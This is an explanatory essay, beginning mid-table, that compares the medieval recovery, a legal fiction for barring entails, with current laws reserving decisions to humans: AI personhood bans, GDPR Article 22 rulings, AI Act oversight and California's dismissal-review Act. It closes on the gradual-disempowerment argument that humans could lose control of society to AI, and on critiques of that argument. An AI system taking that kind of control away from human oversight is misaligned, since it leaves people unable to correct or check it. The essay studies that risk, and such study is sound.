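| A separate deed states who will have the land | The same deed conveys the land to the buyer |
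| The clerks enrol the judgment in the Common Pleas | Enrolment of the deed in Chancery |

Parliament dropped the fictitious steps without replacing them. These included the recompense, which for more than three centuries had been the courts' main reason for holding that the heir was bound. B's children and C now lost their rights because the Act gave B the power to end those rights, and nobody had to pretend that they would receive another farm.

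If A refuses his consent, B can still sign alone, but he can sell only a base fee, which is worth much less. A fee simple that began in fifteen years would be worth about £1,390 today, and the buyer would pay less than that for a base fee. If B dies childless before A, C takes the farm on A's death and the buyer gets nothing. If B outlives A, there is no longer a protector, and B can make a second deed that enlarges the base fee into a fee simple. A careful buyer would make him promise in advance to do so. If B dies first and leaves a son, the power to make the second deed passes to the son, who may want to be paid for using it.

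If A instead has the entail himself and B is merely his heir, A can sell the farm with one enrolled deed and needs nobody's consent. B can do nothing while A lives, since section 20 stopped an heir from disposing of an entail he only hoped to inherit.

### What replaced the fine

Fines had also set a time limit on claims by strangers and allowed married women to sell land, so abolishing them left two more gaps. Time limits on actions for land had ranged from six years to sixty, and some actions had no limit. One of Campbell's companion bills proposed a general limit of twenty years, which Parliament adopted in 1833. A buyer had to wait longer for protection than the five years after a fine, but he got it by staying in possession, without bringing a suit.

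Parliament kept the private examination of married women but dropped the lawsuit that had accompanied it. Under sections 77 to 80, a wife could convey land by deed if her husband joined in and she acknowledged the deed before a judge, a senior Chancery official or two commissioners. The examiner had to ask what she knew of the deed and whether she consented to it. If she did not consent freely, the deed was void as far as it concerned her. An officer of the Common Pleas filed a certificate of each examination and kept an alphabetical index.

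A wife still needed her husband's agreement to sell her own inheritance. Under section 91 of the Act, however, the court could let her convey without him if he was insane, in prison or transported overseas, if nobody knew where he lived, or if the couple lived apart.

### Entails after 1833

Under the Settled Land Act 1882, A could sell the farm as life tenant without B's agreement, which he could not have done by a recovery or under the Act of 1833. The £2,500 stayed in the settlement, so a family could still keep its wealth together but could no longer count on keeping a particular piece of land.

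The property legislation of 1925 allowed entails to continue only as interests under a trust. It also ended the requirement of enrolment and let an adult tenant in tail in possession bar the entail by will, which the 1833 Act had forbidden. The will had to refer to the property, to the document under which he held it, or to entailed property in general. Otherwise, the heir under the entail inherited as before. According to the official notes to the 1833 Act, Parliament had repealed section 2, the ban on fines and recoveries, in 1924. By then the Court of Common Pleas no longer existed, and nobody tried to revive fines or recoveries.

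The Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996 prevented the creation of new entails. Since 1 January 1997, a person who tries to give land "to A and the heirs of his body" has in effect given it to A outright. Existing entails were not affected, and their holders can still end them under section 15 of the 1833 Act. The revised text of that Act also keeps the protector's veto. If the protector loses the mental capacity to manage his affairs, the Court of Protection takes his place, as the Lord Chancellor did in 1833.

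## Which laws now reserve decisions or legal powers to humans, and can they be met in form only?

Several current laws reserve a legal status, a decision or the credit for an invention to humans, much as De Donis reserved entailed land to the descendants of its first holder. Someone who would rather leave the matter to software may try to comply by adding a nominal human, who holds the required post or signs the required decision but has no real influence on the result. Some of these laws are worded loosely enough to permit this. Others require the human to do something, and European judges have twice looked at what determined the outcome instead of relying on a human's formal role.

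### States that deny AI legal personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, for example by owning property or answering a lawsuit. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) notes that the category already includes companies, ships and municipalities.

In 2022 Idaho became the first American state to deny personhood to AI. Its statute, which Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) reproduces, also denies it to nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, land, weather, plants and astronomical objects.

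Both states banned something that no court had done. According to Liebman, the only apparent exception anywhere is Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. The Saudi government never published a document to support the announcement, which was probably a publicity stunt.

The Utah ban binds only public bodies, which Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) lists as the courts, the state legislature, local legislative bodies, and other state or local bodies that decide cases or make rules. A private company doesn't need even a nominal human to comply. If a Utah haulage company lets software choose its customers, set its prices and draft its contracts, the company still owns the lorries and makes the contracts, because it is already a legal person. No court has to recognise the software as one. The software can control as much of the business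 as the owners allow, though it can't sue or own a lorry in its own name.

Idaho's statute also preserves the status of any corporation or other entity that state law recognised before July 2022. This probably means the kinds of entity that existed by then, since protecting only companies formed before that date would be odd. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman summarises, argues that the ban on AI personhood still conflicts with the legal status of companies that operate through AI, and that Idaho should repeal it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that Utah's statute is vague and unconstitutional on its face.

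Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission explains that it would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all legal purposes and bar them from being spouses or company officers, directors or managers. They also could not own property, according to News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. Missouri legislators had proposed nearly the same text in 2025, in the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, and introduced a new version in 2026.

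These bills restrict who may hold a company office, but they would not stop a human director from approving everything the software recommends. General company law requires directors to use their own judgement, though a shareholder or creditor would usually have to sue to enforce that duty.

A passive director may still serve the purpose of the Ohio bill. Its sponsor told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". If the aim is to have someone to hold responsible, a director who never reads the software's proposals serves it as well as a diligent one, provided he can pay the damages. California has pursued the same aim without regulating who holds company office. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system have not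 been allowed to argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Could a company exist without human members?

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that software may not need legal personhood of its own, because it could act through a limited liability company. American statutes leave most of such a company's internal rules to a written agreement among its owners, who are called members. Bayern reads some of these statutes as letting a company continue after it has no members left, still bound by the agreement to act on the output of software. The company would be the legal person, and the software would in practice decide how the company used its rights.

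People disagree about whether the statutes permit a company with no humans behind it. Nobody disputes that software may run much of a company's business, and since 2021 Wyoming has let certain companies describe themselves as managed by algorithm.

Bayern relies on the wide freedom the statutes give the agreement and on the absence of any express rule that a human must always be a member. Matthew Scherer rejected this interpretation in a 2018 article on the legal status of autonomous systems. Many state statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, so Bayern's reading works only if the agreement can override that rule. It is also hard to see how an agreement among members can keep governing a company when it has no parties left. A more ordinary reason for letting a company survive for a while without members is that a sole owner may die and the heirs need time to take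 over.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted in 2018 that such companies were legally possible but thought them dangerous, partly because the usual punishments would not deter them. No court is known to have ruled on the question. The objections based on the purpose of the statutes look stronger than Bayern's reading, but American courts often enforce these agreements as written, so it is uncertain how a court would rule.

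The bans on AI personhood in Idaho and Utah do not clearly settle the question, because on Bayern's theory the company is the legal person, not the AI. A legislature could settle it by requiring every company to have a human member. But companies could easily meet that rule in form only, since a company with one human member who never intervenes is already lawful.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person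 can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The article's full text appears in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023).

The word "solely" seems to leave room for a nominal human reviewer. If a bank clerk clicks "refuse" on every application that a computer has marked for refusal, the bank can claim that the clerk decided. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines they adopted in 2018. They warned companies not to fabricate human involvement and said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. But such guidelines do not bind courts.

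The case before the Court of Justice concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, claiming they were trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

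OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision, even though a different company granted or refused the loan.

The Wiesbaden judges were worried about a gap in the law that could leave OQ with a right to an explanation that neither company was both required and able to give. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The bank might have to explain it, but could not, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked.

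In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that the score could be a decision. It worked through three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The regulation does not define the word. The judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, partly because the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
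- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though the refusal came from the bank.

When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, then, the agency that produces the score has already made an automated decision. The judges saw "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's act, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected has not invoked it, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*.

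The ruling does not make credit scoring unlawful. SCHUFA could still use one of the exceptions, and the Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

It is also uncertain how far the reasoning extends. A 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, a site for commentary on constitutional law, described it as unclear whether a score is a decision, and noted that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The judges set no percentage for what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. If a bank's staff approved a third of the applicants with low scores after reading their files, SCHUFA would have a much better argument that the bank had made the decision.

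### Uber's reviewers and the EU AI Act

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of Uber, which had put humans into its own process. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts, alleging fraud, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that they lost much of their income as a result. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber told them the closure was final.

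Uber argued that its employees had reviewed these cases, so the decisions were not solely automated. The court looked at what the reviewers had done and rejected the defence, finding that the reviews were only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrecy to withhold information that the drivers needed to understand the decisions.

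This ruling bears more directly on the question about the bank clerk than SCHUFA does, because the Amsterdam judges examined the human review and found that it did not count. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice found an automated decision at an earlier stage, so it did not need to examine the work of the bank's staff.

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent reviews that are done in form only, by specifying what the human must be able to do. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them for effective human oversight. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

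An untrained clerk with no power to disagree would therefore not satisfy the Act, but a trained overseer who never disagrees might, because the Act usually does not require a person to check each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

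### California's law on dismissal by software

California's No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies from July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces it. The Act bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use personnel files, witness interviews or other supporting information, but can also use the data the system used to produce its output.

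The last option makes it easy to review a decision in form only. Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker who picked 62 items an hour against a target of 80. A manager opens the log the software used, sees the 62, and signs. He has apparently corroborated the decision, although the log doesn't show that the worker's scanner had been broken for a week. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that the manager must back up the decision with other evidence, but the final text makes that only one of two choices.

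An earlier version was stricter and would have required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. A manager following it would have had a reason to speak to the worker or her supervisor, and might have found out about the scanner.

Under the final Act, the employer still may not use an output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A court could also hold that rereading the same number does not count as corroboration. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Act does not define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts litigation over the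 term.

When software is the main basis for dismissing workers, the employer must tell them so in writing and name a human to contact. The workers can request a description of their own data. But they can't sue for damages under this Act, because legislators removed that right while the bill was going through, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act.

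The penalty is $500 for each violation. Suppose a proper investigation would cost an employer $240 in staff time, and each skipped review counts as one violation. Considering the penalty alone, skipping reviews saves money unless the authorities catch about half of the cases. The authorities can also ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees, so a large employer risks more than the penalty.

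Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. He complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools, according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

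Newsom also pointed to forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency, and the new Act leaves those rules in force for the businesses they cover. They require more of the reviewer, who must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer subject to both could therefore satisfy the Act with the warehouse manager's review and still have to treat the dismissal as automated under the privacy rules.

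### Do human reviewers change the result?

Rules of this kind assume that a person who is free to reject a machine's recommendation will sometimes do so for good reasons. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this by asking 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations in a simulated hiring exercise. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that the researchers had made either neutral or biased towards applicants of a particular race. People who worked alone or with a neutral system chose applicants of different races at equal rates. Those with a biased system followed its preference up to 90 per cent of the time.

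The 90 per cent was the highest figure in the study, not the average. The participants also did not answer to an employer or a court, and might have taken more care in a real job. But they had full authority to choose differently, which is all that some human-review rules guarantee.

Professional experience may not solve the problem. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave AI advice to about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who were making hiring or lending decisions. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. They still used their own judgement, but it did not reliably correct the discrimination.

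A study of real decisions, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), was more encouraging. It examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A fault had caused the hotline's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them information to question the score with.

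That probably explains much of the difference from the experiments. In the warehouse example, the manager sees only the number the software has already used, so he can catch a copying mistake but little else. If he also knows the worker, he might notice that the number is misleading.

A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that a review is nominal. If software is right in 95 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95 times and a reviewer who approves everything will agree 100 times. With only a small sample, an inspector could hardly tell the two apart. The inspector would have to look at the cases in which the software was wrong, as the Allegheny study did, or add deliberate errors to the cases the reviewer is given.

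### Human authors and inventors

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has asked courts in several countries to accept machines as creators. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), as Liebman notes, a federal appeals court in Washington held that his AI system could not be the author of a picture under American copyright law. Thaler also applied for patents on a food container and a flashing beacon, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. A federal appeals court rejected DABUS as an inventor in 2022 because the American patent statute requires inventors to be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023.

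Thaler lost because he would not put a human's name on the form. These rulings leave open how much a person must contribute before he can truthfully be named as the inventor. Guidance issued by the US Patent and Trademark Office in November 2025 addresses this question and treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The named inventor must have conceived the invention by forming a definite and complete idea of it in his own mind. Someone who merely asked an AI system for a better food container and copied its answer would not qualify.

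The patent office can seldom find out whether a human conceived the invention. It presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors, and they sign a statement saying so. A false name will therefore often get through examination. The danger for the owner comes later, if he sues a competitor for infringement. The competitor can then demand the laboratory records and question the supposed inventor under oath. If the competitor shows that no human conceived the invention, the patent is invalid.

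Copyright works similarly. The US Copyright Office advised in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally make a person the author of an AI system's output, though they can own the parts they wrote, arranged or substantially changed. The Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material and largely relies on their honesty.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has been more flexible about patents. In June 2024 it agreed with the other courts, which had rejected Thaler's applications naming only DABUS, that the machine could not be an inventor. But it accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and stated that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The court reasoned that a person who had significantly influenced the result could be the inventor even if he had used AI to reach it.

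## Would the conditions that let recoveries succeed hold for those laws?

A warehouse manager in California may soon be able to approve a dismissal by rereading one number. A patent applicant can already name a human as the inventor, and nobody will question the claim unless there is a lawsuit. Recoveries also began as a few cases a year that nobody questioned. Six conditions helped them grow until the statute De Donis had little effect.

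The table compares these conditions with the present laws. Court rolls and other records support the left-hand column. The other entries are judgements about how the laws are likely to work, because courts have barely begun to apply most of them.

| Condition behind recoveries | Bans on AI personhood | Duties of human review | Rules on human authors and inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone present wanted the result | Often true, if owners delegate willingly | False where a worker or borrower objects | True while only the applicant deals with the office |
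| The losers were absent or unborn | Mostly true | Partly true: they can complain, but may not know that software decided | True until a competitor has a reason to object |
| Nobody inquired into the facts | True of private companies | Depends on the wording of the duty | Mostly true until there is a lawsuit |
| No official defended the restriction | Mostly true | False | Partly true: examiners seldom investigate who had the idea |
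| Lawyers agreed | False | Too early to tell | False |
| Reversal would have upset many titles | False so far | False, but firms may come to depend on quick reviews | True only of patents with false inventors |

### Who can object?

B often learned of a recovery only after his father's death, when it was too late to stop it. A dismissed worker, by contrast, knows at once that she has lost her job and has a reason to complain. The European judges ruled on automated decisions because OQ went to court over her credit score and the Uber drivers over their closed accounts. Their cases are good evidence that a nominal human role can fail when someone contests it, but weaker evidence about decisions that nobody contests. A borrower whom the software turns down may assume that a person read her file, and a borrower whom it approves has no reason to ask whether anyone did.

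A patent application is more like a recovery at first, because everyone present wants the patent and the competitors are absent. But a competitor can still prove years later that the inventor's name was false, whereas B's formedon became useless once the courts held that a recovery bound him.

The personhood bans have no obvious equivalent of B. If the owners of a Utah haulage company let software run it, they give up only their own control. A customer the company injures can sue over the injury, but not over the owners' decision to let software run the company.

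Unlike most entails, duties of human review also have public enforcers. Data protection authorities in Europe and state officials in California can act on behalf of people who have no lawyer. But an enforcer may decline to act, as the authority in Hesse did when it rejected OQ's complaint.

### Would a modern court hear a recovery?

An American federal judge who learned that a recovery was collusive would dismiss it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lord v. Veazie* (1850). In August 1848 John Veazie signed a deed selling Nathaniel Lord 250 shares in a Maine railway company for $6,000 and promising that the company's stockholders had the right to navigate the Penobscot River. Lord sued him on that promise the next month. The two men agreed on the facts, and at their request the trial judge gave judgment for Veazie as a formality so that the case could go to the Supreme Court.

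Both men wanted the same answer. That answer would have harmed a Boston bank that claimed the company's property and the holders of a rival, exclusive right to use the river. None of them knew about the suit while it was before the trial judge, although at least one of those with most at stake lived in Lord's town. Chief Justice Taney held that the whole proceeding was a contempt of court and that the judgment was void.

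His description of the parties closely fits a recovery, in which A and the buyer also shared one interest and hid the suit from the people whose interest conflicted with it. But the Supreme Court was lucky to discover the collusion. Lord and Veazie submitted their case in February 1849, and the judges happened to put it off until the next term. On 28 December an objection arrived from Wyman Moor, a lawyer who was acting for the bank and also had his own claim to protect. An unborn heir could not have objected to a recovery in this way.

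In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the federal government made the objection. A tenant called Roach had sued his landlord, Johnson, for charging more than the wartime rent controls allowed. Johnson answered that the controls were unconstitutional, and the trial judge agreed. Before the judge entered his order, the government showed that Johnson had asked Roach to sue and that Johnson's lawyer had found Roach's lawyer. Roach had never met his lawyer or read the complaint, and he learned the amount of his claim from a newspaper.

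The government did not accuse the two men of inventing any facts. The Supreme Court ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case because one party had controlled both sides of it. It added that judges have a duty to dismiss such a suit when it puts a public interest at risk.

The two rulings are strong evidence that lawyers could not revive the recovery in American federal courts, but they leave room for friendly lawsuits. Taney approved of people with a real dispute agreeing on the facts to save time and money, and American state courts can set their own rules. A more serious limit is that the rulings apply only to lawsuits, and people can evade a duty of human review without one. The manager signs a form in an office and the inventor's statement goes to an examiner, so neither document comes before a judge.

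### Shams and artificial transactions

Judges can also refuse to take a private document at face value. English law calls a document a sham if the parties want outsiders or a court to think it creates certain rights and duties, when they have agreed on different ones or none. Lord Justice Diplock gave this definition in *Snook v London and West Riding Investments* (1967), and a judge was still applying it in 2025 (Hill, 2025, *Determining whether a trust is a sham (Collatory Case)*). All the parties must normally share the intention to mislead.

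The Court of Appeal's *HM Inspector of Taxes v Hitch & Ors* (2001) illustrates the proof required to show that an agreement is a sham. A family wanted to sell farmland for development and was worried about the tax. On paper, they agreed to let the land for 999 years to a Singapore company controlled by their tax adviser, in return for a rent and an annuity starting far in the future. If that agreement had been genuine, the price the adviser later got from a developer would have mattered little to them. Yet he made a long detour to visit them just before he met the developer, and telephoned the next day to report his success. The tax tribunal concluded from these and other facts that the agreement was a sham. The High Court's *Isle Investments Ltd v Leeds City Council* (2021), which reviews more than twenty cases on shams, records that the appeal judges upheld this finding.

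Many avoidance schemes are not shams, however, because the parties mean every step to take effect. For example, some owners of empty English buildings leased them to companies that existed only to take over the business rates, a local property tax, and immediately put those companies into liquidation. Judges accepted that the leases had no other purpose but held that they were not shams, because the companies really held the leases.

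By the same reasoning, a reviewer who never overrules the software is probably not a sham reviewer. He has the power to refuse, and the High Court notes that an unused term does not make a document a sham. He might be a sham reviewer if his employer had given him that power in writing but privately ordered him never to use it. A court would need evidence of that order, or of conduct as revealing as the adviser's detour.

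A recovery would not fit the definition neatly either, because A and the buyer intended the buyer to own the land. A judge can treat one part of a document as a sham, and the crier's warranty was false, but it did not mislead the judges who heard the later recoveries.

Judges can also hold, without finding any pretence, that a transaction is not the kind of thing the statute describes. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to get shares that her company owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She moved the shares into a new company, which handed them to her and closed within days, and she called this a tax-free reorganisation. The US Supreme Court agreed that she had followed the steps in the statute, but held that a reorganisation needed some business purpose.

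The House of Lords did something similar in *Ramsay* (1981), in which taxpayers had bought a ready-made series of transactions that cancelled one another out. The judges looked at the series as a whole and found no real loss to set against tax. In May 2021 the UK Supreme Court applied this approach to leases of empty buildings. It held that councils had an arguable case against the owners, because Parliament meant to tax whoever could in practice occupy the building or let someone else do so.

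The SCHUFA judges also read their statute with its purpose in mind when they looked past a lender's formal decision to the effect of the score. A court that read De Donis this way would have asked whether B had received any land in place of the farm, and the recovery would have failed.

But this method works only as far as the statute's words and purpose allow. Lord Wilberforce, one of the judges in *Ramsay*, said that wanting to avoid tax does not invalidate a transaction unless a statute provides that it does. English judges have disagreed about how far to go. In a farm tenancy case reported in Estates Gazette, two appeal judges looked behind an artificial arrangement that was not a sham, because its purpose was to get round a statute, but a third would have upheld the decision below. In another case, the Court of Appeal refused to ignore 56 leases in a block of flats in Barnet, although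 the landlord had granted them to avoid the effect of an Act.

The warehouse manager could rely on this limit, because a judge could hardly hold that reusing the software's data defeats the purpose of an Act that expressly permits such reuse.

### Do lawyers agree, and what would reversal upset?

Under Elizabeth I, a barrister who attacked recoveries in court risked a public rebuke from the chief justice, whereas lawyers today argue openly about whether AI should have legal personality. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks most legal systems could create a new kind of legal person for AI, but that the usual arguments do not show that they should. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects American politics to recognise some form of AI personhood eventually, because lawyers can argue by analogy from the rights of business corporations.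 *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points to another analogy. The states that ban AI personhood also treat embryos as persons, and if they do so because of what embryos may become, someone could make the same argument for AI.

These are arguments for changing the law in public, whereas landowners who used recoveries left the statute alone and worked around it. Quiet agreement to work around the law is more likely with human review requirements. The California Act does not apply yet, but employers' lawyers will probably write standard forms for the reviewer to sign, and other firms will probably copy a form that has passed one inspection.

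A ruling against recoveries would have threatened people who had never taken part in one, because land passed from one buyer to the next. Past loan decisions would be easier to leave alone. A court can tell a bank to change how it handles future applications without undoing loans it has already made.

The bank might still find the change hard to make. Suppose it receives 200,000 applications a year and a proper review takes half an hour. It would need about sixty full-time reviewers, at a total cost of £2.4 million a year if each costs £40,000. If it has spent ten years with five people approving whatever the software recommends, it no longer has enough staff to obey the court, and it will give that as its reason for needing more time.

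### Delegation that everyone wants

A competitor can put pressure on the bank long before any court does. In this example, proper review adds £12 to the cost of each application, so a rival that skips it can offer slightly cheaper loans. Most borrowers will take the cheaper loan, and the bank's managers may want to skip proper review too.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that pressures of this kind could make people lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) outlines their reasoning. As AI systems become better than human experts in more fields, they take over jobs and then economic decisions. They also produce more and more of the culture people consume. Governments come to run on AI and no longer depend on their citizens' work, so they have less reason to listen to their citizens.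 Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws, while humans "nominally maintain sovereignty".

They and their critics argue from incentives and institutions rather than from recoveries, so the history is an analogy and cannot prove the forecast. The analogy is fairly close, though. The people who hand over control do so willingly and gain by it at the time, as A did when he sold the farm. Those who will live with the result include people not yet born, who can't object. Doctrines about shams are of little use here, because the owners may openly leave the decisions to software.

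*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls "very rough", disputes the forecast. If AI does all the work, the income still goes to company owners, and governments can tax it. Presidents and heads of AI companies keep their formal powers and can ask a truthful AI system whether they are about to lose them. On this view, a few people are more likely to end up with most of the power than humans are to lose it altogether. The author guesses that if AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people intend, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes give no data for this figure.

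Recoveries resemble the outcome this critic expects more than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the power that B and C lost went to A, a living person who could use it as he liked. Much also depends on what "aligned" means, since a system that faithfully does what a bank wants may still treat the bank's borrowers badly.

The notes also argue that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a slow problem gives people time to respond. The history of recoveries is some evidence against counting on people to use that time. Parliament could have stopped recoveries in any decade after 1440 but left them in place until 1833, largely because the landowners who sat in it benefited. That delay is not evidence that people in power would be equally slow to stop something that harmed them.

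Jedlička complains instead that such scenarios leave out opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and the society they describe slides towards disaster without a serious fight. He expects people to organise, and conflict to change the course of events. The Uber drivers' lawsuit and the bills in California and Ohio are early evidence that some people will resist. But general hostility to AI may have little effect on particular decisions, since someone who votes for a ban on AI directors may still take the cheaper loan.

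### Could a later legislature put it right?

A recovery transferred a farm from one family to another human owner. It did not affect Parliament's powers, so Parliament could abolish the procedure when it finally chose to.

Most of the present laws are equally easy to repair. If reviewers in California turn out to approve everything, legislators can restore the independent investigation they dropped from the bill. This would be harder if the legislators had lost control too, because they depended on AI systems to assess how the Act was working, draft the amendment and predict its cost, and could no longer check the answers themselves.

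This makes the possible harm far greater than any a recovery could cause, but no more likely. Legislators have always relied on advisers who knew more than they did, and have sometimes overruled them. No evidence yet shows that legislators would lose the ability to overrule AI advisers, and the critics of Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.
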